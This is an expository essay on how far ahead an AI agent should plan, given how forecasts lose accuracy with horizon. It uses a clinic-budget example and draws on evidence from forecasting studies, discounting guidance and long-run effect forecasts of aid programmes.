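# How far ahead an AI agent should reason about consequences, given how forecasts lose accuracy

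## Forecasts, consequences and planning: the basic ideas

An agent that chooses between acts by comparing their results has to forecast those results, and forecasts generally become less accurate the further ahead they reach. How far ahead such an agent should reason therefore depends partly on how good its forecasts are at, say, one year or twenty, which is an empirical question, and partly on how much weight a poor forecast deserves, which is a question of decision theory. Governments that appraise public works and philosophers who judge acts by their consequences have long faced this problem. It is now also a practical problem for people who build AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and may compare their options by simulating the future.

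### Choosing by expected consequences

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. In its classic form, only actual consequences count, however unforeseeable they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident, and the teenager dies. If actual consequences determine rightness, Alice acted wrongly. Some consequentialists accept that verdict but hold that Alice is blameless, while others judge acts by the consequences an agent could reasonably expect. Whichever view is right, an agent that must act before it knows the results can only rely on what it expects to happen.

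An expected consequence is an average. The agent lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the products, so that a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 units of benefit counts as 100 units. When effects spread over time, the agent does this for each period and then adds the periods:

EV(a) = Σ w(t) · E[V(t) | a], for t = 0, 1, 2, …, T

Here a is the act, V(t) is the value of what happens in period t, and E[V(t) | a] is the average value of that period if the agent does a. The weight w(t) sets how much period t counts; if it is 1 throughout, a benefit in year 20 counts as much as the same benefit today. T is the last period the agent considers. Deciding how far ahead to reason therefore means choosing w(t) and T, and judging how much to trust the agent's estimates of E[V(t) | a] when t is large.

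Suppose that an AI agent runs a clinic's budget and can afford either treatment now or a training programme for health workers. Treatment yields 100 units of benefit this year and nothing afterwards. The training yields nothing this year, but the agent projects that it will then yield 12 units a year for 20 years. If the agent weights every year equally, the training is worth 240 units. However, its running total is only 96 after eight years of benefits and first exceeds 100 in the ninth, when it reaches 108. With the same forecasts, the agent would therefore fund the treatment if it counted eight years of benefits and the training if it counted nine.

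The programme may also have effects outside the clinic. Newly trained workers may leave for the capital or another country, families may move to the district for better care, and a popular clinic may help one local party against another. The agent has no figures for these effects and does not know whether they would be good or bad overall.

### How forecasters keep score

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. Researchers commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does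 not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

A forecasting score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, so researchers compare it with the score a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. For example, four forecasters might each estimate the probability that each of ten clinics will close within five years, and two of the clinics then close.

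| Forecaster | Probability of closure | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| "No change" | 0% for all ten | 0.20 |
| Base rate | 20% for all ten | 0.16 |
| Informed | 50% for four clinics, including the two that close; 0% for the other six | 0.10 |

Skill is the margin by which a forecaster beats such a baseline. The informed forecaster beats the base rate by 0.06. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The last two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, because two in ten of the clinics rated at 20% close, and so do two in four of those rated at 50%. The base-rate forecaster is calibrated despite being unable to tell one clinic from another. Tetlock and colleagues separate calibration from this ability by splitting the Brier score into calibration error, plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves,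 minus resolution, which is the ability to sort events from non-events. For the informed forecaster, this gives 0 + 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. They also point out that the base rate is a demanding baseline, since nobody knows in advance how many events will happen in the period.

Forecasts can stay calibrated even when they look too far ahead to have any skill. A sensible forecaster who knows less about later years moves each probability closer to the base rate, which keeps the forecasts calibrated while their margin over the baseline shrinks to nothing. A forecaster's reliable range on a given kind of question is the longest forecast horizon at which some skill remains.

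### Forecasts of the world and forecasts of effects

Tetlock and colleagues studied questions such as whether a given country would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 or 25 years. These call for state forecasts, which describe how the world will be. An agent choosing between acts needs an effect forecast, which describes the difference an act makes: E[V(t) | a] − E[V(t) | b], where a is the act and b is the alternative. It needs this because an act's consequences, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them, are the things that happen if you do it rather than the alternatives, which excludes anything that would happen either way.

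Skill at state forecasts does not guarantee skill at effect forecasts. The clinic's agent might correctly predict that infant deaths in the district will fall by a third in ten years but have no idea how much of the fall the training would cause. It might also know, from trials elsewhere, roughly what share of deaths better-trained midwives prevent, without being able to predict the death rate. Effect forecasts are also harder to grade. Anyone can check a state forecast by waiting to see what happens, but the clinic can carry out only one of its two options, so someone has to find or create a comparison to learn the difference, for example by training staff at some clinics and not at others.

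### World models, rollouts and planning horizons

An AI agent may get its expectations from a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next from the current state and a given action. The idea goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads and try out actions there first. Researchers do not agree on a definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with limited computing resources. The narrower definition at the start of this paragraph is enough for planning.

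The agent and its environment interact in a loop. In state s(t), the agent takes an action a(t), and the environment moves to a new state with probability P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)). The agent usually observes only part of the new state and updates its beliefs about the rest. To plan, it simulates this loop in the world model. It starts from its beliefs about the present state, tries an action, takes the predicted state as the new starting point, and repeats. The resulting simulated future is called a rollout. The agent produces rollouts for several courses of action, adds up the value along each, and acts on the best. Its planning horizon, T in the formula, is the number of steps it takes into account.

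Designers choose a planning horizon, but the range over which forecasts are reliable depends on the model and must be measured, so the two may not match. A model can generate a rollout of 500 steps as readily as one of five, but each step starts from a state that is already wrong, and the errors compound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control.

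According to the same paper, a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as which observations go together. Predictions of the first kind are effect forecasts. A model fitted to the records of many clinics might show that clinics that train more staff have healthier patients. If rich districts have both more training and better health, the model will overestimate how much training improves health.

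### Three reasons to give later effects less weight

Economists call it discounting when w(t) falls with time. An agent might discount because it prefers benefits sooner, because the benefits may never arrive, or because its estimates of them are noisy. These reasons are easy to confuse because they all lower the weight on year 20, but they justify different weights and depend on different evidence.

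Preference for the present, or pure time preference, means valuing a benefit less simply because it comes later. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance as of February 2026, sets it at 0.5% a year, from a plausible range of 0 to 1%. At that rate, the value of the clinic's training programme falls from 240 units to about 228. Whether a public body can legitimately have any such preference is disputed. The Stern Review of 2006, on the economics of climate change, found it ethically indefensible where it moves large amounts of wealth irreversibly from future people to present ones, and HM Treasury has appraisers of projects longer than 50 years repeat their calculations with the preference set to zero. In an independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended keeping the 0.5% but replacing the repeat calculation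 with a plain display of undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can argue about fairness separately.

The chance that an effect never arrives is a matter of fact, not taste. HM Treasury allows 1.0% a year for catastrophic risk, which covers disruptions that an ordinary appraisal leaves out, such as natural disasters, and includes a small premium for risks that move with the whole economy. Applied alone, this rate gives the training programme a value of about 217 units, or 206 with the 0.5% added. A clinic also has its own risks, such as a ministry cancelling the programme in year six. In the formula, these belong in the probabilities behind E[V(t) | a], though an agent can get the same total by lowering w(t) instead. Freeman and Groom note that any adjustment to the discount rate has an equivalent adjustment to the expected benefits, and they advise against making the rate account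 for too much. The practical danger is counting a risk twice, which happens if the projected 12 units already allow for cancellation and the agent also lowers w(t) for it.

The standard British rate is higher, at 3.5%. It includes another 2% for economic growth, because an extra pound is worth less to people who are richer. HM Treasury leaves this out for health because it holds that a year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Even at 3.5% the programme is worth about 171 units, and the rate would have to be a little over 10% a year to bring that down to 100. Any good case for funding the treatment therefore probably has to rest on doubts about the projection.

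The remaining reason to discount distant rewards is doubt about forecasts of them. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) model agents who are perfectly patient but can only estimate future rewards by mental simulation, which is noisier for more distant rewards. These agents rationally rely on their prior, what they believed before running the simulation, and do so more for distant rewards, which makes them look impatient to an observer. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting, and compare it to a driver who cares about damage to the car but hits a pothole after misjudging it as small from a distance.

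As-if discounting, which comes from noise in forecasts rather than from a preference, shrinks as information improves and would vanish with full information. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. Trouble understanding the abstract task would explain this difference better than a fixed preference for the present. If an artificial agent gives later consequences less weight because its forecasts are noisy, that weight should differ between kinds of question and rise as the forecasts improve.

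### Why expected value might need a further limit

This last reason is puzzling because expected value already accounts for uncertainty. If the agent thinks the training programme has an even chance of achieving nothing, the expected benefit falls from 12 units a year to 6, and a further penalty for uncertainty looks like another case of double counting. Why would an agent that maximises expected value need any limit on how far ahead it looks?

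A perfectly calibrated agent would need to limit its planning horizon, T, only to save computation. Calibration works for values as it does for probabilities, so across all the cases where the agent expects 12 units, the true average is 12. If such an agent could not foresee any difference between the distant consequences of two options, it would expect none, and those terms would cancel out of the comparison. A larger T would therefore not make its choices worse.

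A spreadsheet or a rollout produces a raw estimate, which is not a calibrated belief even when it is unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero for any given true value, and calibrated if the true values average out to the estimate for any given estimate. Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains why an unbiased estimate need not be calibrated. Suppose one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Almost everyone would trust the second more, because a perfect average from three people more often means that a good restaurant got lucky than that the restaurant is perfect. Karnofsky describes how the site BeerAdvocate dealt with this by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's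 average of 3.66. Under that rule, the restaurants would score about 3.97 and 4.70, which reverses their order.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes matters worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this option tends to be one whose value was overestimated, so it disappoints on average. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With thirty options, it is too high by about two. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, stresses that the estimate is inflated but the decision need not be bad. That is right when all the estimates are about equally noisy. When some are much noisier than others, the choice suffers too, because the noisy options come out on top by luck more often.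 Long-range projections are usually the noisy ones. If the clinic's agent found its training programme by ranking thirty candidates, the estimate of 12 units a year is probably too high, even though no single projection was biased.

The remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling each estimate towards a prior, and pulling noisier estimates further. GiveWell concedes that there is often no obvious prior. The agent could base its prior on other training schemes, on health spending in general, or on everything the clinic has tried.

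An agent can do all this and keep expected value as its standard. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, distinguishes what decision theory recommends given the evidence from what it recommends that an agent plan to do once it has estimated the strength of that evidence, perhaps wrongly. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal expects to meet a stranger who will promise vast rewards in exchange for his wallet. He works out that he should plan to refuse some offers that he knows will look 50% profitable when he hears them, because by then he will be overestimating the odds. Moral philosophers have long made a similar distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to investing, where total return determines how good a stock is, but buying an index fund may still be the best way to choose. Similarly, an agent can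 hold that a benefit in year 20 matters fully and also follow a rule against acting on its own unadjusted estimate for that year.

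## How fast human forecasts lose accuracy with time

An agent that shrinks its distant estimates towards a prior needs to know how noisy those estimates are. The longest records are of human forecasts, which researchers have scored for decades. Most of these records cover forecasts made a year or less ahead, a few reach five or ten years, and one small study reaches 25. Nearly all concern state forecasts rather than effect forecasts.

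### Experts at one to five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists in world politics in the late twentieth century and published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Each specialist made predictions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it, on about seventeen variables, such as which party would hold power. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as faster growth, slower growth or about the same, and the specialist gave each a probability.

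Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined this project and other attempts to score long-range forecasts. The table below converts the book's scores into plainer units. The scores come from notes that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, published with the review. The gap is the typical difference between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The last column is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts captured.

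| Forecasts | Gap | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| In own field, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
| In own field, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Outside own field, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Outside own field, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

The specialists' accuracy fell only a little with time. The larger problem was that they predicted very little of the variation in outcomes even one or two years ahead, and knowing the field gave them almost no advantage.

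Tetlock and colleagues reject the claim, often made by critics of experts, that the book proves specialists forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. A chimpanzee would in effect give each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance, which is a very weak baseline. The specialists had trouble beating a stronger baseline, the base rate, when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. If growth stays about the same in 70% of cases, a forecaster who always gives that outcome a 70% chance will easily beat the chimpanzee without knowing anything about any particular country.

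Tetlock and colleagues add that the book had no data that could show whether forecasting is futile beyond five years. Tetlock himself had earlier encouraged the conclusion that it is, writing with Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting* (2015) that expert accuracy in the study "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller decline than that phrase suggested.

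### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock's project included a side exercise with forecast horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts could not be scored until 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2024. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede.

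To give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, the researchers chose subjects that change slowly and left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in change. The table gives average Brier scores. Its base-rate rule assigns every question a probability equal to the true frequency of change for that period.

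| Questions | Ended in change | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecast error, measured by the Brier score, rose by about 0.002 for each additional year ahead on nuclear questions and 0.005 on borders. These slopes overstate how much foresight the forecasters lost, because a longer period leaves more room for change, which makes the questions harder even for someone who knows the base rate. On borders, the forecasters' error rose by 0.09 between 5 and 25 years, but the base-rate rule's error rose by 0.08, so their margin over it shrank only from 0.03 to 0.02. On nuclear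 weapons, the experts' margin grew from zero at five years, when almost nothing had happened yet, to 0.05 at 25. These margins are rough because they come from scores with two decimal places.

In the statistical model for each subject, the forecast horizon and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. Most of the rest presumably depended on which country the question was about.

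Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Averaged over the three horizons, nuclear experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057 (lower is better), while border experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. All the groups were well calibrated, but the nuclear experts were better at telling countries apart. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

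Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear experts had more durable knowledge because the engineering needed to build a bomb is better understood than the politics that moves borders. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. But the experts' assumptions may just have happened to suit the period. Only three countries changed status, which is too few to rule that out.

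Some of the error at long horizons came from faulty arithmetic. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 19% chance in ten years and a 41% chance in 25. The formula is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the probability for one period and n is the number of periods. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than the formula implies. The nuclear experts came closest to it. An agent can make this correction automatically if it has reason to think the risk is constant.

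Averaging several people's forecasts also helped, especially for forecasts 25 years ahead. At that range, a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to combine what each forecaster privately knew. This suggests that forecasters disagreed about the distant future mainly because of random error, which averaging reduces.

#### How much weight the study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues call their study small and exploratory, and they acknowledge its faults. It had only 15 nuclear experts and nine border experts, whom the researchers identified by asking them about their own work. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything under 5% down to zero, so 65% of answers were zero. They spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had also picked easy subjects, and the period turned out to be calm.

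The ranking of forecasters could have changed if events had turned out differently. In 1997, nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and non-experts put it at 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the experts would have had a worse average score on their 10- and 25-year forecasts than the non-experts (0.85 versus 0.73, where lower is better).

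For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a disaster strikes, someone who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and someone who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, hardly worse, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

The researchers also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to 100 years. On this projection, border forecasts become no better than always answering 50% soon after year 50, while nuclear experts still beat that rule after a century. But always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when most things stay the same. The base-rate rule scored 0.17 on borders at 25 years, only 0.02 worse than the forecasters, so they may stop beating it long before year 50.

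### Why distant forecasts can look as good as near ones

Public forecasting websites offer far more data. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav analysed about 48,000 data points from Metaculus and 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook, two sites used mainly by hobbyists. The forecasts looked from a day to ten years ahead. The Metaculus points are snapshots of the community's combined forecast, so one question can supply many closely related points, and the effective sample is much smaller than the total.

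When niplav pooled all the forecasts, accuracy barely depended on how far ahead they were made. The correlation between forecast horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook (a positive correlation means that longer-range forecasts did worse). Comparing whole questions gave correlations of −0.01 and −0.05, so if anything people did slightly better on questions that stayed open longer. But when niplav compared forecasts on the same question, accuracy generally improved on both sites as the question got closer to being resolved.

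These results are compatible because people ask different questions about the near and the distant future. Suppose the staff of a clinic forecast whether the district will still have a hospital in five years. Their error score is 0.02 now and will be close to 0 a month before the date. They also forecast whether the clinic will run out of vaccine next month, with an error score of 0.24 now and 0.10 a week before. Each forecast becomes more accurate as its date approaches, yet in the pooled data the five-year forecast has a twelfth of the error of the one-month forecast. This selection effect hides the accuracy that forecasts lose over longer horizons.

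The way questions close may add to this effect. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 closes early if it happens in 2027, and then counts as a shorter question. If it never happens, the question stays open until the deadline. Long questions therefore include a larger share of non-events, which are easy to predict for anyone who leans towards "no".

niplav also tried to estimate when forecasts become no better than random guessing. The answers ran from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, which is some 80 billion times the age of the universe. For the pooled Metaculus data, merely switching from one type of curve to another moved the estimate from 3.6 years to one day.

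We should expect such numbers when we extend a nearly flat line. If the average Brier score is 0.16 and rises by 0.001 a year, it reaches 0.25, the score of a 50% guess, after 90 years. If it rises by 0.0001 a year, that takes 900 years, and if it does not rise at all, it never reaches 0.25. Random variation in the data can easily change the yearly rise by this much. A curve that has to start from perfect accuracy can instead give numbers that are too small, because it must rise within days to match scores that are already mediocre at short horizons. Averaging over questions makes the estimates worse, since one question with an almost flat line can contribute an extremely large number.

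The selection effect may not last at longer horizons. As niplav points out, a system that moves slowly enough to be predictable over a few years may be close to random over several decades.

### Tournaments with skilled forecasters

From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in forecasting tournaments for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Most questions looked one to six months ahead, but some stayed open for more than a year. In an unpublished report, from which Open Philanthropy reproduces one chart, the project measured how well its members distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't, at different times before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary members did no better than chance. The best performers, known as superforecasters, still did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at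 125.

Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year. But the flat stretch is weak evidence, because questions that stay open for a year may be easier than questions that stay open for four months, as they seem to be on the hobbyist sites.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, some reaching to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, about three years after the forecasts.

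Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

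At three years, the typical participant did no better than those rules. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, and when hardly anything changes, a forecaster can't do much better than predict no change. In the older study, experts forecasting nuclear weapons likewise only tied with the simple rules at five years but beat them comfortably at ten. Forecasting skill on slow-changing subjects can therefore go undetected at short horizons and appear later, once there has been some change to predict.

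In this tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved by 2025 had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were. Their short-term accuracy therefore doesn't help in deciding whose forecasts about 2100 to trust.

### When even short forecasts go wrong

AI progress was the tournament's largest surprise. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes for the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), and experts had given 24.6%.

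On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A general rule such as "expect more change" would have improved the forecasts about AI but made the climate forecasts worse.

AI forecasts did not improve much when people made them closer to the date they were predicting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic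 to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July.

The largest miss came from a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one, and Todd counts hundreds of other important open problems that AI had solved by October.

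Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between it and the old trend. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Progress had been steady on a scale where a benchmark rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Both errors were mistakes about the trend rather than random noise in individual forecasts.

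Other AI forecasts over similar periods did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median respondent to a survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% for 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

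Nearly all of Todd's misses depended on how fast AI systems were improving, so ten forecasts that were too low may all come from the same mistake. A clinic's forecasts of staff numbers, patient numbers and drug prices would have the same problem if they all assumed the same rate of economic growth. Checking many such forecasts against one period therefore gives little evidence of how they would do in another.

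### Why old forecasts teach so little

Researchers could avoid waiting 25 years for results by scoring predictions that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this with forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for instance, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

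Few of the old forecasters said how confident they were, so their calibration can't be measured. Muehlhauser also found that most exercises had no baseline for how hard the questions were, and gave forecasters little reason to aim for accuracy because nobody planned to check their forecasts. Even when one method did better than another, the studies could rarely show why. It is also unclear how well any of these results would apply to a different organisation asking different questions.

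Scoring old forecasts can introduce errors. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 forecasts, in which the researchers treated every prediction as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecaster predicted in 1975 which antennas the deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers scored this as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

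### How to estimate a reliable range

Anyone measuring how far ahead a forecaster can predict reliably should estimate a separate curve of accuracy over time for each kind of question. On the evidence above, the reliable range was at least 25 years for declarations of nuclear weapons but under three years for the typical participant on the tournament's mixed set of questions, so an average would describe neither. An AI agent also needs its own curves, because its errors may differ from people's.

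Each curve should come from repeated forecasts of the same questions. To measure how well it predicts staff departures, the clinic's agent can forecast each year's total five years ahead, then three, then one, and record every forecast. This removes the selection effect, because the same questions appear at every horizon. Questions with several deadlines, such as 5, 10 and 25 years, need only one round of forecasting, but the base rate changes with the deadline, so the baseline must too.

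The quantity to track at each horizon is skill, which is the forecaster's margin over the best simple rule on the same questions. At least three rules are worth trying: the base rate, no change and the current trend. The rule may use only information available when the forecaster made the forecast, because a base rate calculated afterwards makes the forecaster look worse than they were.

The reliable range ends where this margin can no longer be distinguished from zero. That judgment should rest on the number of questions rather than the number of forecasts, and questions that depend on the same trend should count as little more than one. With few questions, a margin near zero may only mean that there is too little data to detect skill, or that too little has changed yet for anyone to show it. The curve should also stop at the longest horizon with known outcomes. A clinic with six years of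 records can estimate its accuracy at five years, but any figure for year 20 would be a guess.

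## How well people predict the effects of an action

Experts' effect forecasts were much more accurate than their state forecasts in a study of 236 villages in Sierra Leone. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2021), in *Long Run Effects of Aid*, followed the villages for 11 years. Half of them had taken part in an aid programme called GoBifo. In 2016, district councils invited all the villages to compete for $2,500 grants, and the researchers asked experts how many would enter. The experts expected 42%, but 98% did. They also expected the entry rate to be 7 percentage points higher in GoBifo villages than in the others, but there was no such difference, and with 98% entering there was hardly room for one. Their state forecast was off by 56 points, while their effect forecast, the only one needed to decide whether to fund GoBifo, was off by 7.

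### Scoring an effect forecast

Researchers score forecasts of a programme's effects against randomised trials, because no village can both join a programme and stay out of it. They choose by lot which villages join, so that the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The later difference between the groups' averages estimates the programme's average effect. To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers often divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. If children's heights have a standard deviation of 6 cm, a programme that adds 0.6 cm has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

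The trial's estimate also contains chance errors, which count against the forecaster. On average,

(forecast − estimated effect)² = (f − τ)² + SE²

where f is the forecast, τ is the true effect and SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. If SE is 0.05, a forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would still have an average squared error of 0.0025. Researchers who know SE can subtract this part.

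Scoring a ten-year forecast normally takes ten years. The economist David Rhys Bernard described a faster method in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund. He chose seven trials that had begun years earlier and would soon have results for some point between years 5 and 10. Forecasters could see only early results, typically from year two. Predicting a year-ten result was therefore like making an eight-year forecast, but Bernard could score it almost at once.

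### Forecasts of effects after five years or more

*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024) reports 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects from 511 people. The participants were academics, members of the public, and forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites. The academics and experienced forecasters did better than the public, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks.

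The experienced forecasters beat the academics on the main measure, a logarithmic score that grades the whole range of effects a forecaster thinks likely. The two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, so Bernard concludes in his Manifund update that the experienced forecasters were better at judging the range of likely effects but no better at picking the most likely one. Every group was overconfident, though the experienced forecasters were the least so. Bernard recruited fewer than 30 of them, so the comparison is less reliable than you might expect from the total of 511.

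The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants advice on forecasting, more detail about the programme or more detail about its setting. They found no sign that any of this improved accuracy, but averaging several people's forecasts did seem to help.

Much of the difficulty in predicting effects is judging how long they will last. The discussant at a talk by Bernard contrasted cash grants in Uganda, where people who received no grant had caught up with recipients after nine years, with programmes for the very poor whose benefits persisted. The effects of GoBifo, another aid programme, fell somewhere in between. From 2005 to 2009, it gave each village about $5,000 and six months of help choosing and running local projects, and a smaller second phase followed. The table shows its effects in standard deviations, along with the average forecast of 126 experts for 2016.

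| Outcomes | Effect in 2009 | Effect in 2016 | Forecast for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and local economy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Local institutions | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

For infrastructure, the average forecast was much closer to the real effect than a prediction that the 2009 effect would persist. For institutions, the two were about equally wrong. Individual forecasts varied widely, from zero to 0.5 for infrastructure. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected an effect on institutions of about 0.25, four times the real one, while 11 of the 23 economics and political science faculty predicted exactly zero. Casey and colleagues were themselves too pessimistic, with average forecasts of 0.15 for infrastructure and 0.01 for institutions. They do not know how to tell in advance which effects experts can predict.

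### Too high on average, but still informative

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their results before publishing. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast for a project was still a good guide to its actual effect.

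Forecasts can be too high and still rank programmes correctly. If three programmes have effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 and forecasters predict 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, every forecast is double the true effect, but the ranking is correct and halving the forecasts makes them accurate. In another version of their paper, DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to improve forecasts by shrinking them and giving more weight to people with good records.

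Whether overestimation leads to a bad choice depends on the alternative. If the clinic's agent were comparing two training schemes and overestimated both equally, it would still choose the better one. But it is choosing between training, whose benefits it has to project, and treatment, whose benefits it knows fairly well. If training really provides 6 units of benefit a year instead of 12, it needs 17 years of benefits to overtake treatment rather than nine.

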